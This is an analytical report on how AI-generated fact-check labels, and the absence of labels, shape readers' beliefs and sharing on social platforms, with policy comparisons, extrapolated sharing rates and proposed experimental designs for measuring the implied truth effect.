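With warnings only, 170 of the 200 claims stay blank: 100 that the AI never checked, 25 that it couldn't settle and 45 that it found true. Of these 170 claims, 100 are true, so a reader should give each blank claim a 59% chance of being true. This policy needs the fewest labels, and if the AI clears a false claim, the post merely stays blank. Facebook's "disputed" tags worked this way, and Community Notes still do.

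If the platform also labels the 45 confirmed claims, 125 remain unlabeled, of which 55 (44%) are true. Pennycook and colleagues proposed this remedy, and some newsrooms already publish confirmations. According to Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026), local newsrooms in Connecticut, North Dakota and California have joined Gigafact, a project whose "fact briefs" give yes or no answers about factual claims. However, the platform will sometimes label a false claim as true, and readers may be less willing to share true posts that nobody has verified, as they were in Study 2.

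Verification labels may also have less effect than that experiment suggests. In *A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges*, Chan, Yi and colleagues showed people in Britain, the United States and Hong Kong five true and five false posts. Two of the true posts carried a "True" label and two of the false ones a "False" label. The labels alone had no direct effect on belief or sharing. If labels in a real feed are equally weak, their side effects will probably be small too.

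With an explicit "not checked" mark, readers don't have to guess whether a claim was checked. A mark on the headline itself might have corrected some of the people in Study 2 who saw both kinds of stamp and still thought that blank headlines had passed a check. But the mark works well only alongside verification labels. If the platform shows warnings and "not checked" marks but no confirmations, the 70 claims that the AI found true or couldn't settle have no label. Since 71% of them are true, a blank would imply that a claim had been confirmed, even for the 20 that are false.

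At low coverage, most posts would carry the mark for unchecked posts. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) notes that people may overlook general warnings once they get used to them. People who kept noticing the mark might come to doubt everything in the feed, as some did after the general warning that Clayton and colleagues tested. No platform seems to have marked every unchecked post. A less intrusive version of the mark would appear only when a reader taps a post to see its status.

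Publishing the coverage rate can correct readers who overestimate how many claims the AI checks, though it doesn't change what a missing label means. In the earlier Bayesian example, a reader who thought the AI checked three quarters of all claims gave an unlabeled claim a 77% chance of being true. If that reader learns that the real rate is 2%, they should lower their estimate to about 50%. The rate is easy to publish, but readers may not use it well, since overall figures did not correct players' errors in the guessing game described earlier.

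The platform also has to publish the share of false claims that get a warning, which is 30% in the example. The AI checks half of all claims, and a reader who relied on that figure instead would give an unlabelled claim a 67% chance of being true, rather than 59%. Even the 30% figure can mislead if it is an average over very different groups. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of Community Notes, points out that when a system covers some communities well and others barely, unlabelled content from the latter can look verified. A useful statement would therefore give separate rates for languages and topics.

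Published policies do not state what share of claims is checked. Full Fact (2025) explains how it chooses claims and says its team can go through only a "tiny fraction" of what politicians, newspapers and social media users produce, but gives no figure. X releases its Community Notes data, so outsiders can calculate the share, but few readers will do so.

Separate marks for "checked, unresolved" and "not checked" give readers the most information. In the example, half of the 100 unchecked claims are true, but only five of the 25 unresolved ones are. With separate marks, a reader could estimate a 50% chance that an unchecked claim is true and a 20% chance for an unresolved one, instead of 44% for both. But the reader would have to know the AI's record. In 2023, ChatGPT answered "unsure" mostly about true headlines, so an "unresolved" mark on those headlines would have been evidence that they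 were true.

Human fact-checkers seldom publish the results that such a mark would require. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports that they drop some investigations that are inconclusive or find no misinformation. An AI has already produced its answer by that point, so publishing it takes little extra work. Tang and colleagues tested an AI system on 537 people, giving them either true-or-false verdicts or probabilities. The probabilities led to more nuanced opinions and made people more eager to use such a system. This result concerns rated posts, not the unrated posts beside them.

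Prioritizing some claims changes which ones stay blank. Suppose the AI uses its ranking to check 80 false claims and 20 true ones, and settles the same proportions of each as before. If it shows both kinds of verdict, 82 of the 134 blank claims (61%) are true. Better targeting therefore makes a blank claim more likely to be true, but only readers who know how the AI chooses claims can tell by how much.

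| Policy | Claims without a verdict | Chance that one is true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 170 blank | 59% | Blanks may look confirmed |
| Warnings and verification labels | 125 blank | 44% | Wrong confirmations, less sharing of unverified true posts |
| Warnings and a "not checked" mark | 100 marked, 70 blank | 50% if marked, 71% if blank | A mark on many posts |
| Warnings and a published coverage rate | 170 blank | 59% | Measuring the rate |
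| Both verdicts, with "unresolved" and "not checked" marks | 25 unresolved, 100 not checked | 20% and 50% | Readers may misinterpret "unresolved" |
| Both verdicts, with priority for likely falsehoods | 134 blank | 61% | Some checks go to a random sample |

*Calculated for 200 claims, half of them true, of which the AI checks 100.*

### Sharing at 10% and 50% coverage

The sharing rates in Study 2 allow a rough comparison of warnings alone with warnings plus verification labels. The experiment labelled 75% of the relevant headlines, far more than any platform is likely to label. Nobody has measured the rates at lower coverage, so the figures for 10% and 50% are extrapolations that Pennycook and colleagues did not report.

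The simplest method keeps each rate as measured and changes only the mix of posts. With warnings alone, people shared 16.1% of stamped false headlines and 36.2% of unstamped ones. If the platform stamps a share c of false posts, sharing of false posts is

16.1c + 36.2(1 − c)

At 10% coverage, this gives the 34.2% calculated earlier, compared with 29.8% with no labels. The same calculation for both kinds of stamp assumes that the share of true posts the checker confirms equals the share of false posts it flags.

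| Coverage | Labels | False posts shared | True posts shared | Discernment | Discernment if spillover shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 29.8% | 40.9% | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 10% | Warnings | 34.2% | 44.5% | 10.3 | 12.2 |
| 10% | Both | 25.6% | 36.3% | 10.7 | 12.9 |
| 50% | Warnings | 26.2% | 44.5% | 18.4 | 18.2 |
| 50% | Both | 20.3% | 40.6% | 20.3 | 20.8 |
| 75% (measured) | Warnings | 21.1% | 44.5% | 23.4 | 23.4 |
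| 75% (measured) | Both | 17.0% | 43.3% | 26.3 | 26.3 |

*Calculated from the Study 2 rates. The last column reduces spillover in proportion to coverage.*

At 10% coverage, both policies make discernment slightly worse than having no labels. With verification labels, people share fewer false posts, but they also share 36.3% of true ones, down from 40.9%. In a feed of 1,000 posts, 800 of them true, a person would share about eight fewer false posts and 37 fewer true ones than without labels. At 50% coverage, both policies clearly help, and verification labels add about two points of discernment.

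The most important assumption is that readers treat unlabelled posts the same way at any level of coverage. Taken literally, it implies that people would share 36.2% of false posts on a platform that had a warning policy but never issued a warning. If spillover instead shrinks in proportion to coverage, people share 29.2% of false posts at 10% coverage with warnings alone, slightly less than they would without labels. Both policies then improve discernment, and verification labels hardly reduce the sharing of true posts. At 50% coverage, the choice of assumption makes little difference.

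The strength of the warnings matters little when coverage is low. At 10% coverage, nine in ten false posts have no warning, so halving the warnings' measured effect would raise sharing of false posts only from 34.2% to 34.9%.

The number of confirmations can also decide which policy is better. With warnings on 10% of false posts and spillover at its full size, adding verification labels leads to better discernment than warnings alone only if the labels reach at least 6.4% of true posts. In the feed of 1,000 posts, that is 51 confirmations for every 20 warnings, or about 72% "true" verdicts. Wisconsin Watch, at 73.7%, would be just above that threshold, while professional fact-checkers as a group, at 8%, would be far below it.

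### More checks and more errors

Human fact-checkers can afford to check few additional claims. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 76% of organisations called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. Three quarters of the 141 that gave a budget had $500,000 or less for the year. An AI can check many more claims for the same money, but it will also make more mistakes, especially if people had avoided the extra claims because they were hard.

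Study 2 had no wrong stamps, so estimating their effect takes a further assumption, which is that a stamp changes sharing equally whether it is right or wrong. Among people who saw both kinds, a FALSE stamp lowered sharing by 13.2 points compared with a blank, and a TRUE stamp raised it by 10.8. With coverage c and error rate e, discernment is then

8.3 + 24c(1 − 2e)

A careful checker that covers 10% of posts and errs on 5% of those scores 10.5 points. An AI that covers 50% and errs on 20% of those scores 15.5, and it loses its advantage only when its error rate reaches 41%. Higher coverage can therefore make up for many more errors, if readers keep trusting the labels after seeing some wrong ones.

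A single wrong verification label can do harm that the average doesn't show. Under the same assumption, people would share a false post 37.7% of the time if it had a TRUE stamp, compared with 26.9% if it were unlabeled. For a reader who expects 5% of labels to be wrong and starts out 50% sure of a false claim, a wrong verification label raises belief to 95%. With warnings alone, people in Study 2 shared unlabeled false headlines 36.2% of the time. A wrong TRUE stamp therefore adds little further harm when readers already treat unlabeled posts as confirmed.

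This suggests that the AI should publish a confirmation only when the chance of error is below 1 / (1 + h), where h is how many times more harm a wrong confirmation does than a correct one does good. The limit is 20% when h is 4 and 5% when h is 19. In *Fact-check?*, Perplexity disagreed with about 16% of the "true" verdicts from Grok that it could assess. If Perplexity was right in every disagreement, Grok would be reliable enough to confirm celebrity news but not a supposed cure for cancer.

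A platform can reduce errors by requiring people to approve each label, but then the reviewers' time limits coverage. In Purnell's seven-month study, volunteers on X gave 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed and 908 for every human one. Even at the AI notes' rate, the study's 35.5 million ratings would support about 117,000 displayed notes, almost three times the actual number.

### Should platforms display confirmations?

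The best argument for displaying confirmations is that people often doubt true claims, as Grok's nearly even split of verdicts suggests. Wack and Warren also cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. In a four-country survey experiment, people were more willing to engage with a correction framed as a confirmation than with one framed as a refutation.

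Fact-checkers rarely meet this demand. Wack and Warren cite one count in which "True" or "Mostly True" verdicts make up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes'. Among 26 organisations with at least 500 checks each, the median share of "true" verdicts is 1.1%. Across all organisations in that database, the share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

The main argument against verification labels is that a post can mislead without saying anything false, as slanted accounts of real events do. A label on such a post would be accurate about the facts but could make the misleading conclusion more persuasive. Publishers could exploit this by building a misleading story around one fact they know will pass a check.

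It is hard to tell how common the problem is. On the roughly 9,800 posts that Grok judged true, X displayed about 64 notes that did not dispute the central claim but objected to something else. This is a minimum, because X displays so few notes. A platform could reduce the risk by confirming a specific claim instead of the whole post. Under an old picture of a flood, for instance, it could write "This photo is real and dates from 2017" instead of "True", though this would help only people who read the sentence.

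X's existing verifying notes are a poor guide to which posts are true, so X could not display them without filtering them first. Wack and Warren suggest testing displaying verifying notes that meet the same standards of evidence and agreement as flagging notes. Those standards would filter out some bad notes, but given how raters scored verifying notes, agreement alone may not be enough.

AI writers might be able to confirm claims too. X's guide for developers lists "not misleading" as a permitted classification, which contradicts Purnell's account of the interface. If the guide is correct, the display rule is the main obstacle to these confirmations.

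### Tools for ranking claims

Fact-checkers already use AI to find claims, but they don't always have a clear idea of how it selects them. Six of the fact-checkers who took part in *Show Me the Work* (2025) used such tools, including Full Fact AI, Logically Accelerate and Rolli. Cost was a barrier in places with fewer resources. One user had watched which claims Full Fact's tool selected from live debates and developed theories about how it selected them.

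*Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (Liu, Gwizdka and Lease, 2024) describes similar complaints about Meta's tool, which ranked claims by signals such as user reports and popularity but did not let fact-checkers see how it combined them. Liu and colleagues built a prototype that scores each claim on whether it is verifiable, likely false, likely harmful and of public interest. Users set the weight of each score with a slider and can add filters by describing them to a language model. The 16 professional fact-checkers who tried it applied the criteria in a hierarchy. A platform with a tool like this could publish its slider settings to show outsiders what it tends to leave unchecked.

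*Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) prompts a language model to rank high-stakes claims about society and claims based on numbers or studies highest. Isolated incidents and hearsay rank low, and predictions are excluded. An AI that followed this ranking would leave many viral rumours unchecked, such as a story that a particular man is abducting children.

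A ranking by harm might put that rumour near the top. In *Fact-checking what matters*, Cunliffe-Jones (2026) proposes a model that fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out since 2024. They assess whether believing a claim would give people a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a specific harm, and whether those people have the means and motivation to act. True statements taken out of context can count as false. The number of believers needed depends on the harm. Changing an election result takes thousands, but one armed believer was enough to attack the Washington restaurant at the centre of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory.

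Reach alone is a poor guide to what an AI should check first. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues applied the model to 112 Full Fact articles on content that was, or might have been, made with AI. They found a substantive potential for specific harm in 46 cases and little or none in the other 66. Most of the claims with a million views or more were among those 66. A claim with a small audience can also do great damage. Few South Africans in 2000 knew of the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, but President Thabo Mbeki did, and he changed health policy because of it.

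The model has weaknesses as a way of choosing which claims to check. Its first question is hard to answer before someone has checked the claim, so an AI would have to start from a guess. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that keeping judgements consistent between people and organisations is a challenge. In 24 of the 66 harmless cases, the claim was harmless because too few people believed it. If an AI left such claims unchecked, the implied truth effect might lead more people to believe them.

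Platforms can also prioritize the claims that users ask them to check, as X does with its collaborative notes. Grok drafts these notes, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). This policy responds to public doubt, but people may not request checks of harmful claims they readily believe.

However it ranks claims, a platform that checks only the claims it selects cannot know how many false ones it misses. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues similarly warn that research cannot draw general conclusions about public claims from fact-checks, because fact-checks are not a random sample of those claims. Checking a random sample of the remaining claims would let the platform estimate how many false ones it misses, but none of these tools or selection rules seems to include this step.

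Suppose an AI prioritizes 5,000 of 100,000 viral posts and finds 3,000 of them false. The platform also draws 500 of the other 95,000 at random, has people check them carefully, and finds 50 false. This suggests that about 9,500 of the other 95,000 are false, so the AI has caught about 24% of all false posts, with a range of about 20% to 30% after allowing for sampling error. A post outside the priority group has about a 90% chance of being true, compared with 87.5% for all posts. The sample adds 10% to the number of checks, and many of the added checks will be of dull or harmless posts, but it lets the platform publish a coverage rate for false claims instead of just reporting that it checked 5% of posts.

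## How to test a coverage policy

Comparing labelled and unlabelled posts in the same feed, a common way to test a warning label, misses the implied truth effect because the effect changes how people treat the unlabelled posts. In the second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, people who saw only FALSE stamps shared stamped false headlines 20.1 percentage points less often than unstamped ones. Compared with a control group that saw no stamps, they shared stamped false headlines 13.7 points less often and unstamped ones 6.4 points more often. Without the control group, an analyst would have counted the 6.4-point increase as part of the stamps' benefit.

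Studies of Community Notes often use posts without notes as the baseline. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compares reposts of posts that displayed a note with reposts of posts that did not. As a check, it tracks a placebo group of posts that resemble the noted ones but never displayed a note, and finds that they spread in parallel with the control posts. An implied truth effect could raise reposts equally in the placebo and control groups, so the check would not detect it.

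*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) uses difference-in-differences. It measures how engagement with tweets that had a helpful note changed once notes became visible, then subtracts the change for tweets without a displayed note. If visible notes increased engagement with the second group, this method would count that increase as a benefit of the notes.

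Measuring the effect requires a control group that sees no labels and some false posts that stay unlabelled in every group. *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports a trial that met only the first condition. In March 2025, Ofcom showed 6,000 adults a mock feed of ten true and five false posts. One group saw "AI has flagged this information as fake" on all five false posts, so Ofcom could not measure how the labels affected belief in false posts left unlabelled.

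### A survey experiment with seven groups

Suppose each participant sees 40 posts, half of them true, in one of seven versions of a feed.

| Group | False posts with a warning | Other marks | False posts left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0 | None | 20 |
| AI warnings, 10% coverage | 2 | None | 18 |
| AI warnings, 30% coverage | 6 | None | 14 |
| AI warnings, 75% coverage | 15 | None | 5 |
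| Warnings and verification labels | 6 | "True" on 6 true posts | 14 |
| "Not checked" marks | 6 | "True" on 6 true posts, "not checked" on the other 28 posts | 0 |
| Hedged answers | 6 | "Unsure" answers on 5 true and 5 false posts | 9 |

*Coverage in this table is the share of false posts with a warning.*

Comparing the three groups that see only warnings would show whether spillover shrinks as coverage falls, which earlier experiments hardly tested. The last three groups also have warnings at 30%, so comparing them with the warning-only group at 30% isolates the effect of the added marks. In the last group, "unsure" answers are equally common on true and false posts, so their likelihood ratio is 1. If these answers change readers' beliefs, readers are drawing a conclusion that the AI's record does not support.

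The software should randomly choose which posts carry a mark for each participant, so that every post appears with a mark for some participants and without one for others. It should draw the posts from a large pool, so that the result for "unsure" answers does not depend on two satirical headlines, as it did in the 2023 ChatGPT experiment. Participants should scroll through the whole feed before rating anything, so that they know how common warnings are when they judge the first posts.

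Researchers should tell all groups that some posts may be false, and should also tell the groups that see labels what the labels mean. Without adding another group, they could test the policy of publishing the coverage rate by telling the true rate to a random half of each labelled group.

### What to measure

The main outcomes are belief in unlabelled false posts and belief in unlabelled true ones, each compared with belief in the same posts in the group without labels. Ofcom's questions suit this well because they can detect small changes that a four-point scale might miss. Participants said whether a post was true or false and then gave their confidence from 50 to 100, and the two answers together place belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Ofcom also paid six pence for each correct answer, which gave people a reason to answer carefully.

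Researchers should calculate discernment twice, once for unlabelled posts and once for the whole feed. A policy can worsen discernment on unlabelled posts and still improve it across the feed if its warnings work well enough. One group of participants should rate accuracy and another should answer the questions about sharing, because rating accuracy first may distort the sharing answers.

Researchers should also ask participants what they think a missing label means. Pennycook and colleagues had people choose from a few answers, but it would be more informative to have them estimate how many of 100 unlabelled posts the AI had checked and found true. Comparing these estimates with the real number would show whether participants overestimate how much the AI has verified. Comparing them with belief ratings would show whether participants' belief in the posts is consistent with their estimates.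 Most participants should get this question last, because it may prompt an inference they had not made.

### How many people it takes

In Study 1 by Pennycook and colleagues, which had 5,271 people in two groups, the estimated implied truth effect was 0.0112 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of about 0.0033. An experiment has 80% power if it has a four-in-five chance of finding a real effect of a given size statistically significant. The smallest effect it can detect with that power is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.0093 in Study 1, so the study was only just large enough to detect the estimated effect.

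A new experiment should aim to detect a smaller effect, because the first published estimate of an effect is often too high. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so the number of people needed to detect an effect of size d is

5,271 × (0.0093 / d)²

Half the original effect is 0.0056, which takes about 14,500 people in two groups.

The estimate of 14,500 people assumes that the number of headlines grows too. Differences between headlines contribute to the standard error, and recruiting more people does not reduce that contribution. If these differences made up 20% of the squared standard error in Study 1, a new experiment with the same 24 headlines would need about 26,000 people. If they made up more than 36%, no number of people would be enough with those headlines. With about 66 headlines, 14,500 people would be enough, and each person could still rate only 24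 headlines.

The calculation also combines true and false headlines. For false headlines alone, the standard error in Study 1 was probably about 0.004, which raises the required sample to roughly 22,000 people.

Seven groups of 7,250 would add up to about 51,000 people. Because all six labelled groups share one control group, making the control group larger allows the others to be smaller. With 12,500 people in the control group and 5,100 in each of the others, the total falls to about 43,000. Ofcom paid each participant £1.20 plus up to 90 pence in bonuses. At those rates, paying 43,000 people would cost at most about £90,000, before recruitment fees and the extra pay for a longer survey. The effect on sharing in Study 2 was larger, so about 1,500 people in each group would be enough to detect a sharing effect half that size.

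Low coverage is the hardest case because even a small spillover onto false posts without warnings can cancel the benefit of the warnings. If warnings have an effect of size w and cover a share c of false posts, the break-even spillover is cw / (1 − c). The table compares this with the spillover Study 1 would predict if spillover were proportional to coverage.

| Coverage | Break-even spillover | People needed to detect it | Spillover if proportional to coverage | People needed to detect it |
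|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0036 | 35,000 | 0.0022 | Over 90,000 |
| 30% | 0.014 | 2,400 | 0.0067 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 0.097 | Under 100 | 0.017 | 1,600 |

*Totals for two equal groups, calculated from Study 1.*

At 10% coverage, a survey of ordinary size could easily miss spillover large enough to make warnings harmful. It could still distinguish between the two assumptions in the previous section, because if spillover stays at 0.011 whatever the coverage, an experiment the size of Study 1 should detect it in the 10% group.

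To make better use of its sample, Ofcom assigned people to 12 groups adaptively, sending more new participants after each round to the groups with the best accuracy scores. This helps find the best label, but it leaves the control group too small to measure spillover well. After four rounds, the control group had 141 people and the group that saw only AI labels had 136. Comparing them could detect only differences of about 2.8 points or more out of 100 in the overall score, two and a half times the effect in Study 1. Ofcom's fifth round is worth copying. It divided 1,800 new people between the best combination and the control, so a lucky result in the earlier rounds could not inflate the final estimate.

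### Experiments on a live platform

Twitter came close to running the right experiment in 2022. It made notes from Birdwatch, the original name of Community Notes, visible to 20% of American users from 27 July to 27 September (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, *Birdwatch*, 2022). About 2.4 million people in the test group paused on a tweet with a note at least once. They were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet such tweets than users who could not see the notes.

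The paper does not report what the two groups did with tweets that had no note. Comparing the groups on those tweets would have directly measured the implied truth effect on sharing, because only one group could see notes at all.

A platform has more than enough data to detect such an effect. In this test, notes cut retweets by about 29%. If notes appear on 7.0% of false posts, as in the 2026 sample of questioned posts, a rise of only 2.2% in retweets of the other false posts would cancel the benefit. (The earlier figure of 3.5% assumed that notes had a larger effect.) The control group retweeted about 0.42% of the tweets it saw. At that rate, detecting a 2.2% rise takes about 8 million views of false tweets without notes in each group. In the busiest two weeks of the test, each group saw tweets *with* notes about 3.4 million times, and false tweets without notes are probably much more common.

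This number is a minimum because the calculation treats every view as independent, as Wojcik and colleagues did, even though the same people and tweets appear many times. The analysis also has to identify which tweets without notes are false, which would require people to check a random sample, as the previous section proposed for measuring coverage.

Only the platform can run such a test, because the test requires controlling who sees notes and logging what each user saw. Li and Bakker showed that outsiders can operate an AI note writer on X, but they could not choose which readers saw its notes. Outsiders could randomly choose which posts the AI annotates, but the same readers would then see posts with and without notes, and comparing those posts would miss the implied truth effect.

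### Users who influence one another

Assigning individual users to different coverage levels may understate the effect. If people who see labels share more unlabelled falsehoods, their friends in the control group will see more of those falsehoods too, perhaps with more likes. Both groups then change, which may shrink the difference between them.

Assigning whole communities reduces this problem. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes such experiments on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The researchers divided the user network into clusters whose members interact mostly with each other, and assigned each cluster as a unit. In parallel, they ran an ordinary test that assigned users individually, and compared the proportion of sharing that stayed within one treatment group in each test. A higher proportion means less influence between groups.

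Varying coverage across communities can also measure how much people influence one another. A platform could randomly assign communities to 0%, 10% or 50% coverage, then hide the labels from a random fifth of users in each labelled community. If those users share more unlabelled falsehoods than people in communities with 0% coverage, the labels have affected them through other people. If users in the same communities who see the labels share even more, the additional rise comes from seeing the labels.

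This design needs many more users because members of a community resemble one another. With 1,000 users in each community, a correlation of just 0.01 between members' behaviour raises the required number of users elevenfold. The number of communities therefore matters more than their size. The design also cannot measure influence between communities, such as when a false story spreads everywhere.

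### Browser extensions and open platforms

Researchers without a platform's help can change what volunteers see in their own browsers. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested a NewsGuard extension that puts a green shield on reliable news sources and a red one on unreliable ones. In 2020, they asked a random group of Americans to install it. At the start, 95% of this group had it working, and 80% passed a second check about three weeks later. Of the 3,337 people who completed both surveys, 968 also shared their browsing records through the survey company YouGov.

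On average, the labels did not measurably change the quality of the news people read or their belief in popular false claims. But the records listed only the pages people visited, not the posts in their feeds, so Aslett and colleagues could not tell how often anyone had seen a source with a shield or one without.

A later extension solved this problem. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of reordering or adding to Facebook, Reddit and X feeds around the 2024 US election. Its extension recorded the 196 million items participants saw over six months and put one survey question a week into their feeds. A test of labels could use such questions to measure belief in unlabelled posts, and the same extension could add AI warnings at a different rate for each group.

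A test of this size would be barely large enough. Stray and colleagues analysed 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, with 2,729 in the control group and about 1,400 in each other group. If participants rated as many posts as in Study 1, comparing one of those groups with the control could just detect an effect of 0.011. But only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and with that many the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.018. The extension also worked only on computers, so people who used the same platforms on their phones would have seen posts there without the experimental labels.

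Open platforms give researchers more control. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) propose testing misinformation labels on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own apps and labelling services. The researchers would run a service that labels false posts and give participants a modified app that shows or hides the labels and records what they view. They would not need Bluesky to approve each study, but they would have to follow its rules and maintain the software themselves. To avoid spreading falsehoods, the app would only simulate reposts of misinformation, so the test could not measure how far posts really travel.

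Condom-Tibau and colleagues say that experiments testing a coverage policy can randomise labels by user or by post. Only randomising by user would reveal an implied truth effect, because randomising by post means everyone sees some labels.

### When a checker goes offline

Sometimes a company changes its labels for reasons unrelated to research. NewsGuard began charging for its extension on 1 July 2020, so most participants in the study by Aslett and colleagues lost its ratings that day. The researchers had planned for this and tracked participants' browsing until 13 July. The shield icons stayed on the screen, but their colours no longer showed whether a source was reliable, so the change did not fully recreate a feed without labels.

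Researchers could learn more from an AI bot's outage. If nobody announces it, readers may go on believing that the bot is checking posts, even though no new post gets a label. A rise in sharing of false posts would then reflect both the loss of warnings and any continuing implied truth effect. To separate the two, researchers could look at false posts of a kind the bot never labelled, such as those in a language it does not cover. If readers had been taking a missing label as a sign of truth, sharing of these posts should fall after an *announced* shutdown.

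Outages are rarely random, however. A bot may fail because a major news event has overloaded it, and such events also produce more false posts. A comparison group helps only if the same event affects it equally. X's limit on who may ask Grok is hard to study for a different reason. Free users could still read the answers that subscribers received, so their exposure to verdicts fell by an unknown amount. A planned, staged rollout is a better test if the platform chooses at random who gets labels first, because everyone still waiting then forms a proper control group.

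### Rules to fix in advance

A platform that has spent money on a labelling system has an incentive to read unclear results favourably, so it should publish its decision rules before collecting data. Those rules should start with the comparison that matters most, because testing six policies separately at the usual 5% level can raise the chance of at least one false positive to about 26%.

A platform could withdraw any policy that lowers discernment across the whole feed, if the entire 95% confidence interval for the change is below zero. The calculation should use the feed's real mix of true and false posts, because half the posts in most experiments are false and few feeds have such a high share. Discernment is not enough by itself, because it hardly changes if belief in true and false posts rises equally, as it did for unlabelled headlines in Study 1. The platform could therefore also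 withdraw any policy that raises average belief in false posts, counting those with and without warnings.

A small experiment will often miss a harmful effect, so a statistically insignificant result should not count as a pass. The platform should expand a policy only if the confidence interval excludes spillover large enough to cancel the warnings' benefit. Aslett and colleagues treated effects below 20% of a standard deviation as negligible. That limit is suitable for judging news habits but would be far too loose here. By a rough calculation from Study 1, it would be about 0.024 on that study's scale, over six times the break-even spillover at 10% coverage.

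If the result is neither clearly good nor clearly bad, the platform can keep the test running at the same scale up to a maximum size set at the start. It should also set the dates for checking the data in advance, because checking five times at the 5% level and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

A platform that uses verification labels needs a rule for how many shares of true posts it will give up to prevent one share of a false post. In the previous section's pessimistic estimate for 10% coverage, the labels and warnings together prevented eight shares of false posts but also reduced shares of true posts by 37. A platform willing to lose at most three true shares for each false one prevented would reject that policy, while one willing to lose five would keep it. The platform could also reword or hide hedged answers if they make people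 believe false claims more than they would with no answer, unless the answers raise belief in true claims by more.
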